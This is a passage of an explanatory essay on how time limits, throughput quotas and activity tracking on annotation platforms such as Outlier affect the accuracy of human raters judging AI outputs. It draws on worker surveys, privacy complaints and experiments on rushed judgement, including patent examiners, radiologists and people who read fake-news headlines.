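Skipping a task may protect the quality of the ratings, since the rater doesn't have to guess, but it can reduce the rater's pay. Two thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid when none were available. A rater who skips a hard task and then waits 20 minutes for the next one might have earned more by guessing. Raters may also worry about their standing. Half found the criteria for staying in good standing somewhat unclear, and another 36% found them very unclear. Vendors had suspended 31% of respondents at some point, usually without pay, though it is unclear how many of these suspensions were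 related to speed.

The survey probably exaggerates how common the problem is, because people with complaints are more likely to answer a union's questions. Suppose that exactly half of the respondents with estimates found them too short, and that those workers were twice as likely to respond as the others. The true share would then be 33%. If they were three times as likely to respond, it would be 25%, and short estimates would still be a common problem.

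Some selection may work in the other direction. People who lost their jobs for missing time targets, or who quit, may have left the networks through which the survey spread. Respondents had been with their employer for a median of one year, so many others had presumably already left.

The survey has limits besides selection. It measured whether workers thought they had enough time, but did not compare their ratings with correct answers. It also covered content moderators, writers and other data workers as well as raters, and AWU-CWA and TechEquity did not break down the answers on time by vendor or type of task. So the figures can't show how often someone judging a chatbot's answer has too little time.

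Workers outside the United States describe similar pressure. In *This is Capitalism*, a 2026 account of data work for Apple's contractors in Spain, Luciana reports "intense pressure to achieve impossible productivity targets". The account draws on personal experience and interviews with colleagues, so it has much the same selection problem as the survey.

### Five minutes on one project, two hours on another

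A single vendor can run very short and very long timers at the same time. A former Outlier worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that some projects had a target average of five minutes per task, and that some of those tasks involved reading, grading and giving feedback on essay-length text. Reading a 1,000-word text once would take three to six minutes at the speeds implied by Bowman and colleagues' estimate for QuALITY stories, so five minutes would leave little or no time to judge it.

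Raters could make up the time only if shorter tasks followed. The former worker also said that when a reviewer marked down someone's work, managers often advised that person to raise their average by doing more tasks instead of going through a proper appeal.

Other Outlier projects allowed up to one hour per task. This left time for much more careful work, but a worker who exceeded the limit lost the task and the hour's pay. A rater 55 minutes into a difficult task therefore has more to lose than one about to miss a five-minute limit, and more reason to submit whatever they have. A long limit removes time pressure only if most tasks take much less time than it allows. It may also be a poor guide to the expected working time, since a vendor can set the expiry well beyond that, as Prolific does with its separate intended and maximum times.

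For one type of work, the same person had two hours per task to make an AI model fail. Workers who didn't succeed in that time earned nothing for the task. A worker who succeeds in 60% of tasks and uses the full two hours each time earns 60% of the advertised hourly rate. Pay depends as much on the model as on the worker, because a more robust model takes longer to break.

This rule could lead the client to conclude that the model fails more often than it does, because a worker who has spent 115 minutes trying to break a model has a strong reason to report a doubtful failure as a real one. Time pressure on ordinary ratings may have the opposite effect, leading people to accept wrong outputs.

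Workers have also filed several court cases against Scale AI in the United States, accusing it of failing to pay them and of misclassifying them as contractors, among other things, according to Dawn. Scale AI declined to comment on the cases but told AFP that it makes its pay bands clear and offers hourly rates equal to or above the local minimum wage. The former worker's complaint is compatible with this, because a company can offer a good hourly rate and still not pay for all the hours someone works. Some lost time may also come from software faults. Outlier acknowledges in *Resolving timeout issues in new testing workflows* that timeouts had disrupted contributors' work, and it promises improvements.

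Workers may hurry even when the limit is generous. Carrer explains that Outlier releases tasks in batches that several workers can see at once, and workers must click on a task to claim it. They earn nothing while they wait for the next batch. One worker, whom the article calls Clara, tried to finish each task as fast as possible so she could start another before other people took the work. If she rarely used the full 20 minutes, a manager looking at her logged times could wrongly conclude that she had plenty of time. Outlier's *Frequently asked questions* describes flexibility as a core value of the platform, but workers who can choose their hours may still have little freedom to work slowly.

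Specialists seem more likely to get long tasks, partly because expert work can take much longer than a five-minute timer allows. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes lawyers, programmers, investment bankers and journalists who train and evaluate AI models through platforms such as Mercor, Surge and Outlier, some for $150 an hour or more. The experts who compared professional work for *GDPval* took over an hour per comparison on average.

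High pay gives clients a reason to limit specialists' time too. Ten minutes of checking costs $25 at $150 an hour and $2.50 at $15 an hour. But a lawyer's hurried opinion may be worth little more than a generalist's, so a client who pays for expertise might do better to buy fewer ratings and allow enough time for each.

AFP reports that Remotasks, another Scale AI subsidiary, pays around one US cent for tasks that can take several hours, while Outlier's advertised rates for experts ranged from $30 to $50 an hour. Because Remotasks workers earn a fixed amount per task, they have a strong reason to finish even long tasks as quickly as the platform will accept.

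### When reading counts as idleness

Some platforms also measure activity during a task. Before starting at the unnamed platform in late 2025, Salomons had to install software that tracked time and calculated a productivity score. The software appeared to count mouse movement as work and pauses longer than a few seconds as idleness. People who scored below 65% risked having their access to tasks restricted.

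Salomons started moving the mouse while reading and between typed sentences. Eventually, Salomons stopped accepting tasks that involved reading or watching videos, because these tasks lowered the score even when done well. This is one person's account, and Salomons inferred from experience how the score worked. But if other workers reacted the same way, the platform would have driven careful readers away from the tasks where careful reading mattered most.

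Such a score can limit reading time more than the task timer does. If it is the share of time with mouse or keyboard activity, a rater who wants to stay at 65% can be inactive for no more than 35% of each task. In a five-minute task, that is 105 seconds, enough to read about 300 to 580 words at the speeds used above. Scrolling and looking things up would presumably count as activity, so the score would mainly penalise people who stop to read closely or think.

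A document that appears to be Outlier's *Contributor Facing FAQs* includes a similar rule. It warns contributors against repeated inactivity and against leaving a task active while browsing other websites, and tells them to pause the timer for breaks. The copy is on a demonstration website and may not reflect current policy. The rule is a reasonable way to stop people from charging for time they spend on something else, but raters also have to browse other websites to check claims, and software can't easily distinguish this from unrelated browsing.

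The most detailed allegations about activity tracking concern Outlier. On 27 October 2026, the European privacy group noyb announced in *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* that it had filed five complaints against Scale AI with data protection authorities in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. According to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report, the complaints allege that up to 19 trackers record people's keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds as they work. DiPLab found that the resulting file could be turned into a video replaying a whole work session. Carrer puts the number of tracking programs at 16.

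Scale AI rejected the allegations the next day, saying that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them (Popular AI, 2026, *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*). By early November, regulators had not found any wrongdoing.

The complaints are about privacy, so a ruling against Scale AI might not give workers more time per task. But tracking could affect how fast people work. Carrer reports that Outlier's automated system uses data on performance and behaviour to decide who gets which tasks. If it favours fast workers, a slow reader could lose future work without exceeding a time limit.

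If the description of the trackers is accurate, Scale AI also has much better evidence on time pressure than any survey could collect. Its records would show how often raters ran out of time and what they were doing in the last minute before submitting. The company could compare those submissions with carefully checked answers to find out how many errors its time limits cause.

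## Experiments and workplaces where the time per item was changed

No vendor appears to have published a comparison of that kind, and no published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people different amounts of time to choose which of two language model outputs they preferred. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) had participants judge whether a model's answers were correct, but it varied the length of the answers and left time limits to future work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) takes its evidence on time pressure from a study of pathologists, and notes that the setting was not software review. *Offloading Score* (2026) gave 20 people one hour and another 20 people four hours to build web applications with AI tools, in order to test a measure of how much people rely on such tools. It did not measure whether people caught the tools' mistakes.

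Two studies recorded how long people took but let them choose their own pace, so neither shows what would happen if an employer changed the time per item. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), people judged whether pieces of content were true. Judgements that took more than 34 seconds were right 74.1% of the time, compared with 67.3% for faster ones. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people with more at stake took longer over their decisions and tended to follow more wrong advice from an AI.

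### Following an AI's advice against the clock

The experiment closest to rating AI output is in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023). People on Prolific prescribed medicines to sick aliens with advice from an AI. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own rules linking symptoms to medicines. Two medicines were correct for each alien, and the one that treated more symptoms counted as the best answer. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, the second-best 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time.

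In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes with no timer or with two. One timer counted down the session. The other showed a recommended 60 seconds per alien, turned orange with ten seconds left, then turned red and went into negative numbers. People could ignore it without penalty, so it resembled an average estimated time (AET) that doesn't affect pay.

| When people saw the AI's advice | Average time per alien, without and with timers | Accuracy | Share of flawed advice followed |
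|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 86 → 44 seconds | 66% → 51% | n/a |
| Before answering | 76 → 41 seconds | 77% → 74% | 41% → 59% |
| After giving their own answer | 79 → 55 seconds | 79% → 76% | 36% → 44% |
| A random mixture of these | 76 → 54 seconds | 73% → 73% | 50% → 44% |

People followed a significantly larger share of the flawed advice when they saw it before answering. That share is close to a false positive rate, although half of the flawed recommendations were second-best medicines rather than wrong ones. Swaroop and colleagues did not report how often people rejected good advice, so the effect on false alarms is unknown.

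Accuracy hardly changed for people who saw the advice first, even though they followed much more of the flawed advice. Flawed advice made up 40% of the total, so a rise of 18 points means that people copied it for about seven more aliens in every hundred. Because second-best answers earned half marks, the extra copying would have lowered accuracy by about five points if people would otherwise have found the best medicine every time. Accuracy fell by only three points, probably because people would have got some of those aliens wrong anyway, and perhaps because they also followed more of the good advice. A manager who tracked only accuracy could have concluded that the timers did almost no harm.

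People also worked much faster than recommended. Those who saw the advice first averaged 41 seconds when the recommended time was 60 seconds. The session timer may have contributed, since the instructions encouraged people to treat as many aliens as possible. Still, a vendor that sets an AET of five minutes can't assume that raters will use all five.

The puzzles differed from most rating work because everything needed to check the advice was on the screen. A rater who has to look up a drug dose or run a program has more steps to complete, and could skip more of them.

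Experts who already know the task may be harder to sway. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 people who work in pathology, more than half of them with over 15 years' experience. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then did so again two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second countdown. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the level needed for one kind of DNA test.

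Wrong advice turned a correct judgement into a wrong one in 19 of 280 estimates (about 7%) with the countdown and in the same number without it. These percentages are lower than a false positive rate would be, because each set of 280 includes the estimates for all the images the AI got right. With so few cases, the experiment could have missed a real change of about four percentage points in either direction.

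When wrong advice prevailed, the final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, with 19 cases in each group. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made these errors more severe. But the errors varied so much within each group (standard deviations of 21 and 17 points) that a gap of eight points between groups this small could easily be chance.

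The evidence is better that the countdown made people rely more on the AI. On a scale from 0 (ignoring its estimate) to 1 (adopting it), average reliance rose significantly, from 0.48 to 0.54. This added reliance wasn't entirely harmful. The countdown raised the average error from 13.6 to 15.3 points when people worked without the AI, but only from 11.7 to 12.2 when they had it, which was not a significant increase.

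Ten seconds may not have felt very short, because pathologists normally make these estimates quickly and by eye. Rosbach and colleagues also point out that pressure in a real laboratory comes from the number of cases, not from a countdown. The same is true for raters on a throughput quota.

### Judgements people can make at a glance

Some time limits seem to improve judgements. In *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016) paid online workers to judge whether documents were relevant to a search topic, and compared the results with editors' judgements. Limiting the time improved the workers' judgements, which were best with 25 to 30 seconds per document. Maddalena's doctoral thesis, *Crowdsourcing Relevance* (2017), describes this as an unexpected result from a series of four experiments.

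A limit of 25 to 30 seconds may not have been tight for this task. *Hear Me Out* (2023) reports that in an earlier study, people judging relevance spent about 10 seconds on a 100-word document and about 25 seconds on a 1,000-word one. Reading 1,000 words in 25 seconds means reading 2,400 words a minute, about seven times the fastest ordinary reading speed used earlier for QuALITY stories. People were clearly skimming, and a 30-second limit would have left most of them enough time to do so. The limit may have helped by keeping online workers from switching to something else.

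Workers can judge relevance by skimming because a relevant document usually contains many signs of its subject. Suppose a document has 20 sentences, ten of which mention the topic, and a hurried worker reads seven at random. The chance of missing every mention is about one in 650. If the worker is looking for a factual error that appears in only one sentence, the chance of missing it is 13 in 20.

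The result therefore probably carries over to some ratings of AI output, such as whether an answer is in the right language, on the right subject or openly rude. It is a poor guide to factual accuracy and also seems a poor guide to comparisons of long answers, which took the raters in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* about seven minutes. Because Maddalena and colleagues measured agreement with editors, an improvement could mean that workers accepted fewer irrelevant documents, rejected fewer relevant ones, or both.

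People hurry even over a short text if the limit is tight enough. In *Fake news, fast and slow*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020) asked 1,012 people whether political headlines described real events accurately. Each person saw 16 headlines, half of them false. One group had no time limit. The other group judged each headline twice. They first had seven seconds, the average reading time for a headline in a pre-test, and had to answer while memorising a pattern of dots. They then saw the headline again and answered without a limit or a memory task.

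People believed more false headlines when they answered quickly. They believed true headlines about as often either way, unless the headlines clashed with their politics. People who had to hurry were more likely to reject those true headlines than people who answered once at their own pace.

The effect was moderate. If false headlines were the baseline in the regression, as the pattern of results suggests, reconsidering cut the odds of believing a false headline by about a third. Someone who believed 30% of false headlines at first would believe about 23% after reconsidering.

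In signal detection terms, people who accept more false headlines and reject more true ones have mainly become worse at telling them apart. If they accept more false headlines but no fewer true ones, they have also become more inclined to accept headlines in general. Bago and colleagues combined a time limit with a task of memorising dots, so some of the effect they found may come from the memory task rather than the time limit. Sultan and colleagues, whose participants had no dots to memorise, found no significant shift in the threshold for accepting a headline.

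People judging headlines in these experiments relied on what they already knew and on how plausible the headline sounded. A rater with no time to look anything up is in much the same position, at least when judging a short answer to a factual question. A time limit could reduce accuracy more for a long answer, because the rater may never reach the sentence with the error.

### Errors that take a search to find

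Radiologists look for abnormalities that could be almost anywhere in a scan, and hurrying seems to make them miss more. Sokolovskaya and colleagues tested this in a 2015 pilot study with five radiologists and 53 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis. According to Radiology Monthly's *Significant Number Of Misses and Mistakes May Occur* (2015), the researchers sorted the scans into four levels of complexity. Each radiologist reported on 12 randomly assigned scans at normal speed and a different 12 at about twice that speed.

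The radiologists made major misses in 6 of 60 reports (10%) at normal speed and 16 of 60 (27%) at the faster speed. Four of the five radiologists did worse when they hurried. The difference was statistically significant, but with so few reports, the true increase could be from about 3 to 30 percentage points. This result covers only missed abnormalities, so it doesn't show whether the radiologists also reported more abnormalities that weren't there.

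In an interview, *Increasing Speed Of Radiology Interpretations Increases Interpretation Errors* (2015), Sokolovskaya acknowledged that the study was small and called for a larger one at several hospitals, with a mix of cases closer to a normal workload. A two-year study at a London teaching hospital found that speed mattered less than other human and technical factors, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* (2020). But that study looked back at routine work, where radiologists may slow down for difficult scans and speed up for easy ones. It could therefore find little connection between speed and error even if making them all work twice as fast would do serious harm.

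The pilot study is probably more relevant than the headline experiments to checking programs and long factual answers. A bug in one line of a program, like a small lesion in a scan, is easy to miss if no one looks there. But the radiologists knew what normal scans look like and had trained for years to examine them systematically. Raters may not have such habits, so the same cut in time could hurt their performance more.

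Time pressure can also lead people to check larger pieces of work at once. In interviews for *Quick Build, Careful Check?* (2026), some participants in hackathons, where teams build software against a deadline, said they preferred to have AI write small pieces of code that they could review one by one. When time ran short, they accepted larger pieces and reviewed them less closely.

The largest body of evidence on checkers whose time is cut comes from the US Patent Office. Its examiners must search earlier patents and publications to decide whether an invention is new and not obvious. The office sets the hours for each application by technical field and the examiner's pay grade, and each promotion cuts those hours by roughly 10% to 15%. An examiner who handles simple tools gets 19.7 hours per application at grade GS-7 and 10.2 at GS-14. For artificial intelligence, the figures are 45.1 and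 23.4 hours.

In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) followed about 9,000 examiners through their promotions, using more than a million applications decided between 2001 and 2012. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical group, so promoted examiners were not simply getting better inventions. Examiners granted 68% of applications overall, and the grant rate increased by 10 to 19 percentage points as an examiner rose from GS-7 to GS-14, depending on how the researchers accounted for experience. Examiners also searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take especially long to prepare.

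The extra grants could have been correct if junior examiners had been rejecting too many good applications. To test this, Frakes and Wasserman looked at inventions whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where patent offices use similar standards but spend more on each application. Patents granted by promoted examiners were less likely to be granted in Europe and Japan too. This suggests that at least some of the extra grants were mistakes, though it can't show how many.

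Besides reducing examiners' hours, promotion to the top grades lets them sign off on decisions without a colleague's review, which could also make them more lenient. But the grant rate had already risen by 7 to 15 points by the time examiners reached GS-13, when a colleague still reviewed their decisions and their hours had fallen by 39%. The researchers also compared each examiner with their own record at earlier grades, so the result doesn't simply reflect lenient people getting promoted.

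The office enforces the hours through a quota, which it checks every two weeks and at the end of each quarter. Examiners can therefore take time from an easy application and spend it on a hard one. The extra grants happened anyway, presumably because the examiners' total time had become too short. Raters on a throughput quota could have the same problem, although a patent examiner who loses ten hours still has far longer to search than a rater with five minutes.

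### When accepting is the quicker way to finish

Frakes and Wasserman expected time pressure to make patent examiners grant more applications, and not just to increase both wrongful grants and wrongful rejections. Patent law presumes that an application is valid, so an examiner who can't set out a reason to reject it has to grant the patent. Granting also requires almost no written justification, while even a weak rejection takes longer to write and creates more work when the applicant replies.

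The table compares how the quickest way to finish relates to the errors people made in each setting.

| Study | Cut in time per item | Errors missed | False alarms | Quickest way to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swaroop and colleagues, advice shown first | 76 to 41 seconds on average | More (41% → 59%) | Unknown | Copy the advice |
| Rosbach and colleagues | No limit to 10 seconds | No clear change | Unknown | Enter any estimate |
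| Maddalena and colleagues | Time limits, best at 25 to 30 seconds | Agreement with editors improved | Not separate from errors missed | Either answer |
| Bago and colleagues | No limit to 7 seconds, with a memory task | More | More for true headlines that clashed with people's politics | Either answer |
| Sokolovskaya and colleagues | About half the usual time | More (10% → 27% of reports) | Unknown | Report nothing |
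| Frakes and Wasserman | About half the hours | Probably more | Probably fewer | Grant the patent |

When hurried, people missed more errors in all three settings where letting an error pass was the quickest option. They also missed more errors with headlines, where both answers took a single click. Hurry can therefore do harm even when accepting is no quicker than rejecting, but a quicker way to accept probably makes the harm worse and more one-sided.

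In Swaroop and colleagues' experiment, timers raised the share of flawed advice people followed by 18 points when they saw the advice first, but by only 8 points when they had already answered on their own. In each case, the quickest way to finish was to go with the answer they already had, whether it was the advice or their own. In an earlier study by Cao and colleagues, as summarised by Swaroop and colleagues, people usually relied on an AI less when they had less time to reconsider their own answer after seeing its advice. Time pressure may therefore favour whichever answer comes first.

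For a rater judging correctness, that answer is usually the model's. Approving and rejecting it may take one click each, but the rater can approve it at any moment and has to find an error before rejecting it with good reason. Some tasks make rejecting take even longer. Beck and colleagues, for example, required half of their raters to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one.

Suppose a rater has five minutes per answer and needs two of them to describe any error, which leaves three minutes to find one. With the invented values from the earlier speed-accuracy curve, an unbiased rater misses 26% of errors after three minutes and 19% after five. A rater who finds an error at four minutes must choose between a rushed explanation and a late submission, whereas one who finds nothing can approve the answer just before time runs out. A vendor could reduce the imbalance by stopping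 the clock while the rater writes, or by asking raters to justify approvals in equal detail.

Preference comparisons have no default option such as accepting. Choosing either output takes the same effort, so a hurried rater might choose the one that looks better at a glance, which does harm only when that output is the worse one. The patent and advice studies can't show how often that happens, because nobody in them had to choose between two complete pieces of work.

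### Why giving the time back may not undo the harm

More time does not help everyone equally. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) gave 393 people either 10 or 30 minutes to read seven documents and write an essay. The documents were about a company that had contaminated a town's water and offered to help clean it up if the town dropped its lawsuits. People in a pilot without a time limit took 20 minutes on average, so 10 minutes was tight and 30 was generous. Some participants could use a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o for all or part of the time.

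After the essay, participants judged eight statements, four of them false, about the documents and rated how trustworthy each document was. Essays received credit for valid arguments, references to documents and comments on the documents' reliability.

| Access to the chatbot | Essay score, 10 → 30 minutes | Statements judged correctly | Documents' trustworthiness rated correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
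| None | 2.75 → 5.76 | 50.0% → 57.9% | 35.3% → 44.3% |
| Last third of the time | 1.86 → 5.77 | 52.7% → 55.4% | 35.6% → 39.0% |
| First third of the time | 3.80 → 4.51 | 51.1% → 54.6% | 28.5% → 37.7% |
| Throughout | 3.49 → 4.71 | 50.3% → 59.4% | 28.3% → 34.0% |

Tripling the time raised the share of statements that people judged correctly by only 3 to 9 percentage points. Answers of "I don't know" got no credit, and the scores don't distinguish between accepting false statements and rejecting true ones. People judged the statements after reading, so the scores measure what they had taken in rather than how well they could check a claim with the documents open.

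The essays improved much more, but mainly for people who had started without the chatbot. With the extra 20 minutes, those people added about two arguments that the chatbot had not given them, while people who had used it from the start added almost none. Zhi and colleagues suggest that early access to the chatbot may have narrowed their thinking.

A rater who starts by reading a model's argument might similarly spend extra minutes going over the same points instead of looking for evidence the model left out. The comparison is loose, since the participants were writing essays, not looking for mistakes. The researchers also found no case in their tests where the chatbot misrepresented a document, so the participants had few errors to find.

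Having people answer before they see the AI's advice may sometimes help more than a longer time limit. In one group studied by Swaroop and colleagues, the timing of the advice varied at random from puzzle to puzzle. On hard puzzles with a timer, people in this group who tended to follow flawed advice scored 55% when the advice came first and 70% when they answered first. This result was exploratory, and answering first also took longer. Answering first would be a much larger burden for a rater checking a long program, who would have to write the program first.

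People may also keep working faster after a time limit is removed. In an earlier experiment, Swaroop and colleagues had 159 people work four five-minute shifts, with timers on in every other shift. After working with the timers, people stayed fast in later shifts without them. The timers did not significantly change how much flawed advice people followed when they saw the advice first (51% without timers and 56% with them). The researchers then designed the larger experiment so that each person worked under only one condition.

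This makes it harder to interpret studies that switch the same people between short and long limits. For example, the pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' study made estimates from images with and without a countdown in the same session. If those who started with the countdown kept up the pace afterwards, the comparison would understate the countdown's effect. Similarly, a vendor that lengthened its timers for a week and saw no improvement could wrongly conclude that extra time doesn't help, when its annotators may have kept working at the old pace.

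Reconsidering a hasty judgement may not fully correct it. Before their main experiment, Bago and colleagues ran a similar test with 623 people and politically neutral headlines. Some participants answered in a hurry and then reconsidered without a time limit. Even after reconsidering, they were worse at telling true headlines from false ones than people who had answered only once, at their own pace. Giving a rater more time to review a rushed rating may therefore improve accuracy less than giving a new rater enough time from the start.

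## Laboratory limits and production targets on one scale

Three minutes is very little time to search a long story and plenty of time to read a paragraph. To compare laboratory limits with production targets, one can divide the time allowed by the reading load, which is the time a person needs to read once everything the judgement depends on:

coverage = time allowed / reading load, where reading load = number of words / reading speed

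At 50% coverage, a rater can read half of the material. At 100%, the rater can read all of it once but has no time left to think, look anything up or fill in the form.

Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute and fiction at 260. The table uses 240 throughout. Older research often gave 300, which Brysbaert considers too high. Using 300 would raise every coverage figure by a quarter but leave their order unchanged.

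| Task | Time per item | Words to read | Reading load | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an answer in a story (Pang and colleagues) | 45 seconds | 5,000 (assumed) | 20.8 minutes | 4% |
| Judge a debate with the story open (Parrish and colleagues) | 90 seconds | 5,000 (reported) | 20.8 minutes | 7% |
| Judge an answer about a story (Wen and colleagues) | 3 minutes | 5,000 (assumed) | 20.8 minutes | 14% |
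| The same, if the story has 5,000 tokens | 3 minutes | 3,750 (converted) | 15.6 minutes | 19% |
| Answer a question about a story (Bowman and colleagues) | 5 minutes | 5,000 (assumed) | 20.8 minutes | 24% |
| Check a maths solution (Kirchner and colleagues) | 45 seconds | 270 (counted in one example) | 1.1 minutes | 67% |
| Compare or check two responses, GlobalLogic | 5 minutes | 1,000 (assumed) | 4.2 minutes | 120% |
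| Compare two short stories, no limit (*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*) | 5.2 minutes (median) | about 1,000 (reported) | 4.2 minutes | 125% |
| Audit an answer from Bard, 2023 | 3 minutes | 500 (assumed) | 2.1 minutes | 144% |
| Fact-check one response, GlobalLogic | 5 minutes | 500 (assumed) | 2.1 minutes | 240% |
| Read, fact-check and rate a response, GlobalLogic | 15 minutes | 500 (reported) | 2.1 minutes | 720% |

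All the laboratory story tasks use QuALITY. Parrish and colleagues report that its stories are about 5,000 words long. Wen and colleagues report an average of about 5,000 tokens, or about 3,750 words by the common rule of thumb that an English token is three quarters of a word. The maths figure is the word count of the sample task in Kirchner and colleagues' appendix, with each number counted as a word.

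The figure of 500 words for the 15-minute task comes from the Guardian's report, which *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) reproduces. The table assumes the same length for the five-minute fact-checks and for the three-minute audits that Bloomberg reported and OSNews' *Google’s AI chatbot is trained by humans who say they’re overworked* also describes. Bard's answers may well have been shorter, which would raise the coverage.

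### What raters had time to read

Laboratory time limits look much stricter than commercial ones on this measure. Raters in the story experiments had time to read between 4% and 24% of the text, while the commercial raters had time to read the output at least once. The five-minute fact-check allows about 17 times the coverage of the three-minute reading task.

Reading faster would not let a rater finish a 5,000-word story in three minutes. Brysbaert cites a rough calculation that the eyes take in about seven letters at each stop and make about four stops a second. That is 1,680 letters a minute, or 280 words at six characters a word, including the space. One researcher put scanning for particular words at 650 words a minute, which would get a rater through 39% of the story in three minutes. According to another review that Brysbaert cites, people can't read more than 1,000 words a minute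 without a severe loss of understanding. Even at that speed, a rater would cover only 60% of the story.

One participant in Bowman and colleagues' study scored 89% with five minutes per question. Reading a whole 5,000-word story in that time would require 1,000 words a minute, so this person was probably good at finding the right passage as well as a fast reader.

Raters also had to read more than the story. In one reading task that Wen and colleagues reproduce, the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument total about 200 words, or 50 seconds of reading. That leaves 130 seconds for the story, enough to read about a tenth of it. The form also had a box for the rater's reason, and typing even one sentence would have used up more of the time if it counted toward the limit.

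In the 90-second debate experiment, two maximum-length arguments would have taken about 42 seconds to read, nearly half the time allowed.

In the commercial tasks, the time left for judgment depends on how many responses the rater has to read. A single 500-word response takes about two minutes to read, which leaves 13 minutes of a 15-minute timer or three minutes of a five-minute timer. However, the Guardian's figure is 500 words "per response", and a preference comparison has two responses. If the five-minute task contains two 500-word responses, reading takes 4.2 minutes and the rater has about 50 seconds to check, compare and rate them.

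Differences in reading speed matter more when there is so little time to spare. Brysbaert found that most adults read non-fiction at 175 to 300 words a minute. At 300, the rater with two responses has 100 seconds left after reading them, but at 175, reading takes 5.7 minutes and time runs out before the end of the second response. People also read English more slowly when it is their second language. Wen and colleagues recruited only native speakers for the reading task, so their raters had an advantage over any commercial raters who work in a second language.

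Reading to catch a mistake may be slower still. In the Minnesota Speed of Reading test, one of the older tests that Brysbaert discusses, students read college-level paragraphs and marked the one word in each that didn't fit. Students averaged 154 words a minute in 1928 and 130 in 1978. At these speeds, a 500-word response takes 3.2 to 3.8 minutes, leaving less than two minutes of a five-minute timer for checking outside the text. The maths example would take about two minutes, so 45 seconds would cover roughly 40% of it instead of 67%.

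The maths example may also be shorter than many of the solutions trainers saw, because training for correct answers made solutions longer. If a solution doubled in length and the question stayed the same, coverage at 240 words a minute would fall from 67% to 37%. A fixed time limit can therefore become much tighter during an experiment.

The story comparison gives some idea of how much coverage people choose for themselves. With no limit, the median judgement took 125% of the reading load. The slowest rater's median was 167% and the fastest rater's was 43%. (*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* describes the stories in one place as having 450 words each. Two of those take just under four minutes to read, which would put the median at 139%.)

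People who only have to say which of two texts they prefer seem to want slightly more time than it takes to read both once, or about five minutes for two 500-word responses. Five minutes is much tighter for someone who also has to check whether the responses are true.

### Counting the evidence as well as the output

The commercial limits are less generous than they look in the table, because the reading load excludes the web sources that commercial fact-checkers use as evidence. For the story experiments, the reading load includes the evidence, which is the story itself.

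The comparison would be fairer if both cases counted only the output and the question, or if both also included the evidence. Suppose checking a claim means reading an 800-word web page, and a 500-word response contains one to ten claims that need checking. The total is then 1,300 to 8,500 words, which takes 5.4 to 35 minutes to read.

| Task | Coverage of the output alone | Coverage with the evidence |
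|---|---|---|
| Judge an answer about a story, 3 minutes | 360% | 14% |
| Audit an answer, 3 minutes | 144% | 55% with one page, 8% with ten |
| Fact-check a response, 5 minutes | 240% | 92% with one page, 14% with ten |
| Fact-check a response, 15 minutes | 720% | 277% with one page, 42% with ten |

If only the output is counted, the three-minute reading task is more generous than a three- or five-minute commercial task. If ten pages of evidence are also counted, the five-minute fact-check has the same coverage as the reading task. The ranking therefore depends mainly on how many claims a commercial rater has to check, and that number isn't given for any of the reported time limits.

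The pages and their length are invented, and raters don't need to read a whole page to confirm a date. They can search a web page for a name, just as they can search a story for a scene. But on the web they first have to find the right page and decide whether to trust it, and a word count doesn't include that time.

Popular Science also reports that Google's 2023 instructions in some cases required no more than a quick web search, so a rater might have looked up one claim and relied on memory or general impression for the rest. The Guardian's rater in 2025 had to fact-check the response, which suggests more lookups, but the 15-minute timer also left more time for them.

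For programs, coverage is a poor guide to whether the limit is long enough. The sample problem in Wen and colleagues' appendix has about 120 words, which take half a minute to read, and the programs are short, so ten minutes is enough to read everything several times. Yet raters used more than nine of the ten minutes on average, because they had to work out what the code did and try it on tests. Coverage can show that a rater didn't have time to read everything, but not that they had enough time to judge what they read.

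### What the minutes leave out

Two limits with the same coverage can put raters under different amounts of pressure. The laboratory limits were hard caps, while many of the commercial ones seem to be targets or averages, so the laboratory limits were harsher on long and difficult items. For example, a 1,500-word response takes 6.3 minutes to read, so a five-minute cap would stop the rater before they finished reading. A rater with a five-minute average can make up the time later, unless the vendor closes the task at the limit or penalises each overrun.

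Most of the experiments paid raters on easier terms than commercial annotation does. Wen and colleagues and Parrish and colleagues both paid more for correct judgements, and raters in the debate experiment learned immediately whether they had been right. Kirchner and colleagues came closer to commercial conditions by paying trainers for completing the work and not telling them whether their judgements were correct. But these trainers did not risk losing pay or future work if they took too long, as some commercial raters say they do.

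Laboratory raters also work for much shorter periods. The maths trainers worked for four hours at most. The 45 raters in Wen and colleagues' study worked roughly 150 hours in total, or a little over three hours each, which a full-time commercial rater would work in a morning.

Laboratory time limits are harsher because the raters have less practice than commercial annotators. In the 90-second debate experiment, accuracy rose by about four percentage points between a rater's first ten tasks and last ten, and months of practice might bring larger gains if the tasks stayed similar. But long work also causes fatigue, and it may make raters increasingly likely to accept items, as happened with the students who matched faces.

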